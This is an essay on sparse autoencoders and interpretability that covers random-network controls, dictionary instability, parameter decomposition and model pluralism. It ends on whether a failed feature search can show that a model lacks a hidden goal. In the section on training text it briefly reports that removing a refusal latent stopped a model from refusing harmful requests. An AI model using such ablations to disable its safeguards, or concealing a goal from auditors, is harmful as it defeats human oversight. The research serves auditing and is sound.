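If we train a TopK SAE with three latents and k = 1 on the results, its error is lowest when each latent points almost exactly at the middle of one cluster.

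| Word | Input | After the random map | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0.1, 0) | (0.83, 0.36) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.82, 0.16) | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| bread | (0.1, 1, 0) | (−0.61, 0.63) | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| rice | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (−0.62, 0.43) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| May | (0, 0.1, 1) | (0.03, −1.04) | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| June | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | (0.18, −0.96) | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

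The reconstruction error is only about 1% of the total squared length. A researcher would label the latents "animals", "foods" and "months", and could use these labels to predict perfectly when each latent is active. But the clusters were already in the input, the map has learned nothing, and no later step uses its output.

These coefficients reflect a lucky choice of random map, since another could have put two clusters close together. That rarely happens in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because random directions there are nearly always close to perpendicular.

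Linear maps preserve superposition too. If an input is a sparse sum f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …, multiplying it by any matrix W gives f₁·Wd₁ + f₂·Wd₂ + …, a sum with the same strengths but new directions. A real network also has nonlinear steps, which could destroy this structure or add to it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing with language models. They made random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, either by restoring the weights from before training or by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK SAEs on every version. For 100 latents from each SAE, a separate language model wrote a description and used it to judge which highlighted tokens really activated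 the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control experiment kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, even if the word was the same. The scores then fell almost to chance. Good scores therefore depended on consistent input and didn't require training. The control doesn't show that training contributes nothing, though, because a trained network can't perform its usual computation on random input.

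Earlier controls had been more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. The newer results partly agree, since random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored fairly low, though the gap between trained and random models narrowed with size. Heap and colleagues suggest why chess might differ. A word like "serendipitous" is rare in text, so it is already a sparse feature of the input, even for a random network, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be sparse in the record of a game.

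The trained networks did differ from the random ones on another measure, the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens:

H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + …)

Here each p is the share of the latent's activity that falls on one token. A latent that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low, because most latents detected one or a few tokens. Latents in the noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy isn't proof of abstraction and is informative only for latents that also have a good description.

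Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. They also point out that a random network still computes something, even if it only passes on the structure of its input, and an SAE might describe that correctly. A random network may even add structure. When they passed artificial sparse data through an untrained two-layer network, the output was only slightly easier to describe sparsely than the output for pure noise, although the inputs had differed greatly in this respect. Some of the sparsity an SAE finds could therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from training.

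### Dictionaries that have learned very little

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and instead limited what the dictionary could learn. They used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, about 160 of which were active on average. The table gives variance figures for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and editing scores for BatchTopK SAEs.

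| Dictionary | What training can change | Share of variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and directions up to 37 degrees from a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The thresholds and the decoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | Only the encoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

In the editing test, researchers might copy latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves other facts. On description scores, the soft-frozen dictionary got 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.90. When a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent, even the frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE at one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues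 explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen dictionary is only partly random, because training can turn its latents toward the network's features. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction r, and the network has a feature with direction f at right angles to r. The latent can move to 0.8·r + 0.6·f without breaking the limit, so its dot product with the feature rises to 0.6, and its encoder can learn to read f exactly. The soft-frozen dictionary's good scores are therefore weak evidence that random dictionaries do as well as trained ones. The fully frozen dictionaries are a better test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Their editing scores are still surprisingly high, perhaps because the editing test involves learning which latents to copy, and many directions that each match a feature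 poorly can add up to roughly the right one.

The researchers also built artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the features. Crowding this many features into 100 dimensions makes them hard to recover, because interference typically changes a reading by about 0.4 times a feature's strength, but a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them from the same data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common features.

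### The choice of text

If SAEs mostly learn common features, their latents should depend on the text they are trained on. Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* by training two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used web text and the other chatbot conversations. Each explained about 81 per cent of the variance on its own kind of text and about 75 per cent on the other kind.

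The difference was larger for refusal. The researchers calculated a refusal direction as the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests. A single latent from the chat SAE approximated this direction about as well as 32 latents from the web SAE. Removing that latent's direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction did.

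The researchers then trained SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before its chat training. Training on the base model with conversations produced an SAE that reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. For this purpose, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of network. But the two networks are closely related, so this doesn't show that the network hardly matters. Kissane and colleagues also trained only one SAE for each condition, and the random starting point affects which latents an SAE learns.

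The latents depend on the text used to train the dictionary, but they may still describe the network's computation. A network uses its refusal mechanism mainly when someone asks for something harmful. Web pages contain few such requests, so a dictionary trained on them may have no latent for refusal even though the network has the mechanism. A list of latents from one kind of text may therefore be incomplete or misleading for another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), for example, reports that latents in Gemma 2 for whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new kinds of question.

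### Same activations, different computations

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that features of the activations can differ from features of the model, which are the ones its own computations use. Better scores and more varied text wouldn't remove this more basic difficulty.

In one of their examples, two networks have identical early layers, so both have the same activations for blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. The later layers of one network use colour and shape separately, while those of the other have a separate rule for each of the four combinations. A method that uses only these activations must give the same answer for both networks, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

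Networks also produce activations that nothing uses. This is a smaller version of another of their examples, in which three neurons compute an approximate square:

a₁ = ReLU(x), a₂ = ReLU(x − 1), a₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

output = a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃

The output is exactly x² when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At x = 2, the activation is (2, 1, 0) and the output is 4. The output depends only on how far the activation extends along (1, 2, 2), so adding (2, −1, 0) to the activation would not change the output. At x = 2, 64 per cent of the activation's squared length lies in directions that don't affect the output. An SAE would also have to reconstruct that part, and there is no way to tell from the activations alone that it is irrelevant.

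Here we can tell which direction matters just from the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq think this would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups. Latents for the unused directions could still look meaningful, because they would be active when the network performs a particular task.

Even a perfect reconstruction may contain a great deal that makes no difference to the network's behaviour. This is the reverse of the problem with reconstruction errors, which may leave out something that does. Strevens's procedure would remove the irrelevant detail from an explanation, but SAE training rewards keeping it.

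A reader replied that, in the shapes example, we should be able to tell from the activations alone that colour and shape vary separately. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the later layers treat them separately. In the discussion under the essay, its defender also agreed that the argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title contains the word "may". How strong the argument is depends on how much unused structure real networks have, and the examples don't show that.

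Another reader pointed out that the weights alone aren't enough to explain a network either. A classifier that separates A from B could be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and we can learn that only from the data. A good explanation therefore has to mention the data, but it is a mistake to attribute a pattern in the data to the network's computation without checking that the network uses it.

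### Each design assumes a geometry

An SAE's design also limits which features it can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show this in *Projecting Assumptions* by working out the region of activation space in which each latent can be active. For a ReLU SAE, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the SAE can give a concept its own latent only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

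Suppose that, in two dimensions, concept A produces the activation (3, 0), B produces (0, 3), C produces (1, 1), and an empty input produces (0, 0). The point for C lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no straight line can separate it from them, and no ReLU latent can be active on C alone. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can have such a latent, because it keeps only the latent with the largest reading active. If its three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), their readings at C are 1, 1 and 1.42, so only the third latent is active. At A, the readings are 3, 0 and 2.13, so only the first is active.

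In exchange, a TopK SAE assumes that different concepts lie at different angles and all need the same number of latents. It can't use one latent for a concept that lies on a line and several for one that fills a plane, whereas a ReLU SAE can. Hindupur and colleagues designed another SAE, SpaDE, to handle concepts that have curved boundaries and concepts that differ in dimension, and report that it found concepts the others missed.

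A dictionary can consist of points instead of directions. Bhalla and colleagues describe one that reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of a few of these points. Such a dictionary would represent the weekday circle by points along it.

A ReLU SAE can only return concepts with flat boundaries, so finding such concepts isn't evidence that the network represents its concepts that way. Researchers have better grounds for their assumptions when they choose a design because other evidence supports its geometry. The assumptions are then deliberate idealizations, and comparing several designs can show how much these assumptions affect the result.

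### From activations to weights

A transcoder describes the computation more closely because it learns to predict a component's output. In the squaring example, a transcoder from x to the output wouldn't need latents for the unused directions. But it can still produce the right output through a different computation from the component's, as in the example of two inputs that are always equal. Chughtai and Bushnaq list transcoders among the methods that use more than the activations at one place, but doubt that the basic version of any public method handles all their counterexamples.

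Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide up the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights in the network as one long vector θ and looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on that add up to it. Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

loss = MSE(θ, P₁ + P₂ + …) + α·D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ)) + β·S

The first part is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. To compute the second, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output on input x, then adds up only the few that contribute most to get κ. D measures how much the output changes when the network runs on κ instead of θ. S penalizes complicated components, such as those that read many directions or extend over more layers than necessary. The numbers α and β set the balance between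 the three parts.

A map from two numbers to two shows what such a decomposition looks like. The map (x, y) → (2x, x + 3y) is the sum of two parts, one that reads only x and one that reads only y:

(2x, x) + (0, 3y)

On the input (1, 0), the second part contributes nothing, so we can delete it. But the same map is also the sum of a part that reads x + y and a part that reads x − y:

(x + y)·(1, 2) + (x − y)·(1, −1)

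If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first version needs only one part at a time and the second needs both. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the first needs both and the second needs only one at a time. Parameter decomposition would therefore divide the same weights differently for different data. But its components must always add up to the network's actual weights, a kind of constraint that SAE latents don't have to meet.

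Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks with known mechanisms, including the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues and one that computes more functions than it has neurons. The method recovered these mechanisms with small errors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a successor to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The successor saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

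They also set a stricter test for which pieces are needed for an input. Deleting the other pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, should not change the output. Random deletions can miss failures of this test because opposing effects can cancel, as with reconstruction errors. If 50 supposedly unneeded pieces raise a token's score by 0.1 each and another 50 lower it by 0.1 each, deleting a random half typically shifts the score by about 0.5, but deleting just the 50 that raise it lowers the score by 5. An intermediate version of the method used random deletions. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the most damaging deletions and trains the pieces so that the output stays the same under them.

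Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method balances sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders under standard training, produces pieces that are about as interpretable, and splits single features into many narrow ones less. They found pieces of attention layers that span several heads, and they changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand. However, the model is tiny by current standards, and the team that developed the method also ran the comparison. They acknowledge that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

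### What interventions add

The three methods idealize different things, so evidence for one description isn't automatically evidence for another.

| Method | What it simplifies | What it can get wrong even with a small error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activations that a chosen set of texts produces | Which parts of an activation later layers use |
| Transcoder | The relation between a component's inputs and outputs on those texts | How the component produces the output |
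| Parameter decomposition | The weights that the network needs for each input | How to divide weights that the texts always use together |

Interventions can distinguish computations that look the same on ordinary text. We could remove the colour from the activation for a red square, and leave the shape, in each of the two networks that process coloured shapes. The network that reads shape separately should still recognize a square, but the one with four rules might not recognize anything.

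*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that changing an activation along a direction can have the intended effect on behaviour without revealing how the network normally produces that behaviour. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but later layers don't use it. The second number is always 0 on real text, but changing it would affect later layers. The direction (0.71, 0.71) mixes the two. If we take the French activation (1, 0) and set its component along this direction to the value for English, we get (0, −1). The output may now change to English, but only because we changed the second number, which never varies on real text.

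Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish claims about association, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened on a particular input. If a layer's activations predict refusal, that layer contains information about refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result rules out other refusal mechanisms or shows that the same change would work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals).

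## What follows when different dictionaries give different features?

On the multiple-models reading, two dictionaries can give different features for the same network, as long as each is useful for its own purpose. This is easiest to accept when researchers deliberately train dictionaries of different sizes. But the features also differ when researchers change only the random initialization, which they don't choose for a purpose.

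### Larger dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of several sizes and found that one latent in a small dictionary can correspond to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and ordinary text encoded in base64.

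Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that splitting is not the only difference between dictionaries of different sizes. If it were, we could merge the narrow latents to get the broad one back. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones.

One way to test a dictionary for completeness is to add latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. In a comparison of two GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to "make sure", and its direction had a dot product of only about 0.3 with the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding latents like these usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. Gaps are unsurprising in the smaller dictionary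 because it has no more latents than the activation has dimensions. New latents still appeared as the dictionaries grew to 12,288 latents.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a first SAE. The second SAE represented each direction using about four of its 2,304 latents. It represented the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

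This is suggestive, but an SAE always returns a sparse sum, and this one explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Features that often occur together can also have similar directions without one being part of the other, as with "Christmas" and "December". To show that the network builds its Einstein feature from simpler ones, researchers would have to check, for example, whether later layers respond to the German part of the Einstein direction the same way they respond to the German feature elsewhere.

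Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### The same dictionary, trained again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents when trained on Pythia 160M with about 33,000 latents each, and 30 per cent when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 each.

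Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had good descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss features that are easy to interpret.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that researchers can measure and improve consistency. Their measure is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, over the best one-to-one pairing of latents. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, with the most frequently active latents averaging 0.96 and the rarest 0.51.

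A score of 0.80 is possible even when far fewer than 80 per cent of latents match. If 60 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 per cent would pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, while Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. A larger study by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, supports Paulo and Belrose's result. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared them with other designs. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had any latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

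| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95 per cent of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83 per cent | 81 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88 per cent | 62 per cent | 3 per cent |
| TopK | 64 | 89 per cent | 52 per cent | 10 per cent |

The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average and may explain part of the conflict. In the table, the most stable design explained the least variance.

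Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem. Two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents, different combinations of k latents always give different activations, and the data are varied enough. For a dictionary of m latents, a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² examples is enough, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 16,384 latents and 32 active, that is about 10²⁰⁰ examples, whereas Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Real SAEs also never reconstruct the data perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity can determine a dictionary in principle, but not how consistent real dictionaries will be.

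Researchers can also raise consistency by making the dictionary smaller. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, but about 90 per cent of the latents died. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer live latents, but they didn't compare their results with an ordinary SAE of that size.

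### Different latents in the same plane

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still describe the same activations. Suppose a network uses every point in a plane. Dictionary A has three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents. But the nearest directions in A and B are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents count as shared if the threshold is 0.7.

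Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane recurred in nearly every SAE, while latents for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of recurring.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space. But that region had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of 768, so the overlap is less impressive than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. They also found that removing unstable latents affected the network's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

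The stable latents are harder to dismiss as patterns that any network would pass on from its input. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though the latents' descriptions could still score well. Measuring stability therefore showed a difference between trained and random networks that description scores can miss.

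Two researchers who agree on the entire dictionary can still disagree about which features are present in an activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. For example, if we put all six directions from A and B into one dictionary, we can write the point (1, 0) as either the 0-degree direction at strength 1 or the sum of the 60- and 300-degree directions, each at strength 1.

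### Independent lies

The best-known argument for keeping several false models comes from the population biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that biologists can't maximize a model's generality, realism and precision at once. A fisheries model fitted to one lake may predict next year's catch precisely but be useless for other lakes. Simple equations for predators and prey apply to many species and give exact numbers, but leave out most of the biology. Levins preferred general and realistic models that predict only whether a quantity will rise or fall.

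Choosing a dictionary involves similar tradeoffs. For example, a researcher who studies refusal might reasonably give up some generality and train an SAE only on conversations, since Kissane and colleagues found that such an SAE describes refusal more compactly.

Levins also proposed a way to learn from models that are all false, describing truth as "the intersection of independent lies". If several models simplify a problem in different ways and lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one model's false assumptions.

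Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this confuses agreement between models with evidence about the world. If we know one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if they are all false, they may all imply something false, perhaps because they share a mistaken assumption.

In 2006, Weisberg replied that robustness analysis, as philosophers call Levins's method, supports a conditional claim. By varying the models' other assumptions, we learn which shared part produces the result. We can then say that if a real system has that part, the result will follow unless something else interferes. We still need ordinary evidence to find out whether the system has it.

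Weisberg's example is a result about fishing that goes back to the mathematician Vito Volterra. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

change in N = rN − aNP

change in P = bNP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, and a and b measure the effects of predation. Over time, N averages m/b and P averages r/a. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the averages are 50 prey and 10 predators. If fishing removes both at a rate of 0.25, r falls to 0.75 and m rises to 0.75, so average prey rise to 75 and average predators fall to 7.5.

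The equations falsely assume that prey never run out of food. If we instead limit the prey to 200 in the absence of predators and fishing, fishing still shifts the balance, from 50 prey and 7.5 predators to 75 prey and 3.75 predators. The result holds in both models because it comes from assumptions they share, that predators depend on prey for their growth and that prey die mainly from predation. Before applying the result to real fish, we have to check that these assumptions are true of them.

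### How independent are two dictionaries?

Orzack and Sober's objection is a serious problem for arguments that rely on agreement between SAEs. SAEs that differ only in their random seed share a design, a training objective and a set of texts. If they find the same latent, we can rule out the seed as its source, but we can't rule out anything they share.

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that a network represents a certain property as a direction. A method reports such a direction 90 per cent of the time if it exists and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. One positive report raises the probability to 82 per cent. A second positive report, from an equally accurate method with independent errors, raises it to 95 per cent. If the second method always makes the same errors as the first, the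 probability stays at 82 per cent.

SAEs share some errors. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, so a researcher who compared only those SAEs could have concluded that the networks themselves fail to represent general features on some inputs where they apply.

Barez and colleagues recommend looking for findings that hold across several SAE designs. This is better than comparing SAEs that differ only in their random seed, because the choice of design affects which concepts an SAE can extract (*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, 2026). But the usual designs all reconstruct activations by adding up directions, and they all reward sparsity. More independent evidence requires methods that don't share these assumptions.

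| Comparison | What differs | What remains the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | The random start | Design, objective, text and activations |
| Two SAE designs | How the SAE selects active latents | Sums of directions, sparsity and usually the text |
| SAE and supervised probe | The probe learns from labelled examples, with no need for sparsity | The activations and the use of a linear direction |
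| SAE and parameter decomposition | The decomposition divides the weights and has to preserve the output | The preference for few active parts on each input |

Researchers have begun to compare SAEs with probes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does so on known concepts, measuring whether a method finds each concept and keeps it separate from the others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a way to break a probe's direction w down into latents. If latent i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

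f₁·(w·d₁) + f₂·(w·d₂) + …

The probe is most sensitive to latents with a large w·dᵢ. The method then changes latents to test whether they affect the network's behaviour, since a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use.

A convincing test of a refusal feature could combine all three approaches. Researchers would train an SAE on conversations, fit a probe to labelled requests from another source, and decompose the weights. They would then choose one candidate from each method before looking at a new set of requests, to guard against latents that match the probe only by chance. If the three candidates identified the same new requests, and changing each had the same effect on refusal, the agreement would be unlikely to come from sparse reconstruction alone.

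### One true decomposition?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one decomposition that is correct whatever we want to explain, so they question whether researchers should expect their methods to converge. Biologists describe a neuron's firing as one event when they study a brain circuit and as the opening and closing of ion channels when they study the cell, and neither description is the only real one. Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need different models for different explanatory aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

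This is a good defence of feature splitting. The broad base64 latent may be best for explaining why a model recognizes encoded text, and the three narrow ones for explaining which character it predicts next. It is a weaker defence of seed instability, because the latents from different seeds are alternative descriptions at the same level. Those from one seed don't explain how those from another work in the way that ion channels explain how a neuron fires.

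Veit (2020), in *Model Pluralism*, distinguishes several positions on when a phenomenon needs more than one model. Many philosophers accept that different aspects of a phenomenon need different models, which is enough to justify dictionaries of different sizes. Keeping dictionaries trained from different random seeds to answer the same question requires a stronger claim, that even one aspect can require several models. Veit accepts this claim for almost every aspect of every phenomenon. But someone who believes in a single correct decomposition could also train many dictionaries to search for it.

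Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues for the opposing aim of "carving neural networks at their joints". The case for privileged parts is stronger for a network than for an ecosystem, because a network with fixed weights performs a definite calculation. For example, whether a network uses colour and shape separately is a fact about that network that an intervention can reveal.

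But the weights alone may not determine the parts, because the simplest way to divide the weights can depend on which inputs occur, as it does in parameter decomposition. A defender of privileged parts could specify the inputs, for example as the network's training text. A pluralist would reply that someone who studies jailbreaks has good reason to choose other inputs. Both could still agree that, for given inputs and a given measure of simplicity, some decompositions are better than others.

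### Where pluralism stops

Pluralism doesn't allow two researchers to make contradictory claims about the effect of the same intervention, but different dictionaries can lead them to make different interventions. Suppose that the activation is (1, 0) when a model refuses a request. Dictionary A represents this activation with one active latent, at 0 degrees. Removing that latent leaves (0, 0), and the model complies. Dictionary B uses two active latents, at 60 and 300 degrees. Removing the one at 60 degrees leaves (0.5, −0.87), and the model still refuses.

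One researcher might report that refusal depends on a single latent, and the other that the model still refuses after a single latent is removed. Both can be right, because they changed the activation in different ways. But if they predict different answers when we subtract (1, 0) from the activation at the same layer and token of the same prompt, at least one of them is wrong, and we can run the network to find out which.

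Researchers who report that they removed "the refusal latent" should give the vector they subtracted, the layer, and the prompts. Otherwise, we can't tell whether two conflicting reports describe the same experiment.

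## Can an idealized feature model show that a network lacks a capability or a goal?

When researchers subtract a vector and a model stops refusing, they have shown that the vector affects refusal under those conditions. This result holds even if their dictionary is missing most of the network's features. But a developer about to release a model often wants to know that something is absent, such as a hidden goal or a dangerous skill. Failing to find a feature for it supports the conclusion that it is absent only if the dictionary would have shown the feature had it existed.

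The ideal gas law illustrates the problem. At 100 °C and half an atmosphere, a mole of steam fills about 61 litres. If we raise the pressure to 2 atmospheres at the same temperature, the law predicts 15 litres, but the steam condenses before reaching that pressure, leaving about 0.02 litres of water. We can't use the law as evidence that steam never condenses, because it ignores the attraction between molecules, without which steam can't condense.

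Van der Waals's equation, which includes the attraction between molecules, correctly predicts that a gas will not condense above a certain temperature, about 31 °C for carbon dioxide. This prediction is informative because the equation could have predicted condensation there.

### How a search can miss

Suppose that a network has a certain goal, and a researcher reads the labels of an SAE's latents without finding it. This could happen for several reasons:

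- The relevant concept is too rare for a dictionary of that size to have a latent for it.
- The information is in the reconstruction error.
- The network represents the goal on a curve, or many latents each carry a small part of it.
- A more specific latent has absorbed the relevant one on the inputs that matter.
- The latent exists, but its label is wrong or incomplete.
- The latent exists, but none of the texts in the search activated it.

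Templeton and colleagues studied the effect of rarity in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. Someone who inferred from a missing latent that the model didn't know a borough would have been wrong about roughly 13 of the 32.

They also took between 100 and 200 words from each of four categories, such as chemical elements and animals, and compared how often each word occurs in text with whether it had a latent. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were live, so the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept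 that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The rule comes from one family of SAEs and from concepts with one-word names, so it may not hold for goals. A missing latent also doesn't mean the reconstruction lacks the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Later layers could use that combination, but a researcher who searched the labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

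Labels can mislead even when the latent exists. According to *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), labelling methods typically give each latent a single description, although many latents respond to several concepts. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly criticizes naming latents after the examples that activate them most strongly. Most text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. A researcher searching the labels for one of the latent's other meanings would have no reason to examine it.

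### What a clean search is worth

The miss rate m is the probability that a search finds nothing when the goal is there. Suppose that we start with a probability p that the network has the goal, and that the search never raises a false alarm. After a clean search, the probability is

p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

With p = 10 per cent, this gives:

| Miss rate | Probability of the goal after a clean search |
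|---|---|
| 92 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

The first row corresponds to the SAE designs that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Failing to find a randomly chosen feature in such a dictionary would be almost no evidence that the network lacks it.

The starting figure of 10 per cent is a matter of judgement, but a clean search multiplies the odds by m whatever they were before, so people who disagree about the starting figure can still agree on what the search adds. False alarms matter less than misses here. If the search that misses half of all goals also raised an alarm for 20 per cent of networks without one, the probability that a network has the goal after a clean result would be 6.5 per cent instead of 5.3.

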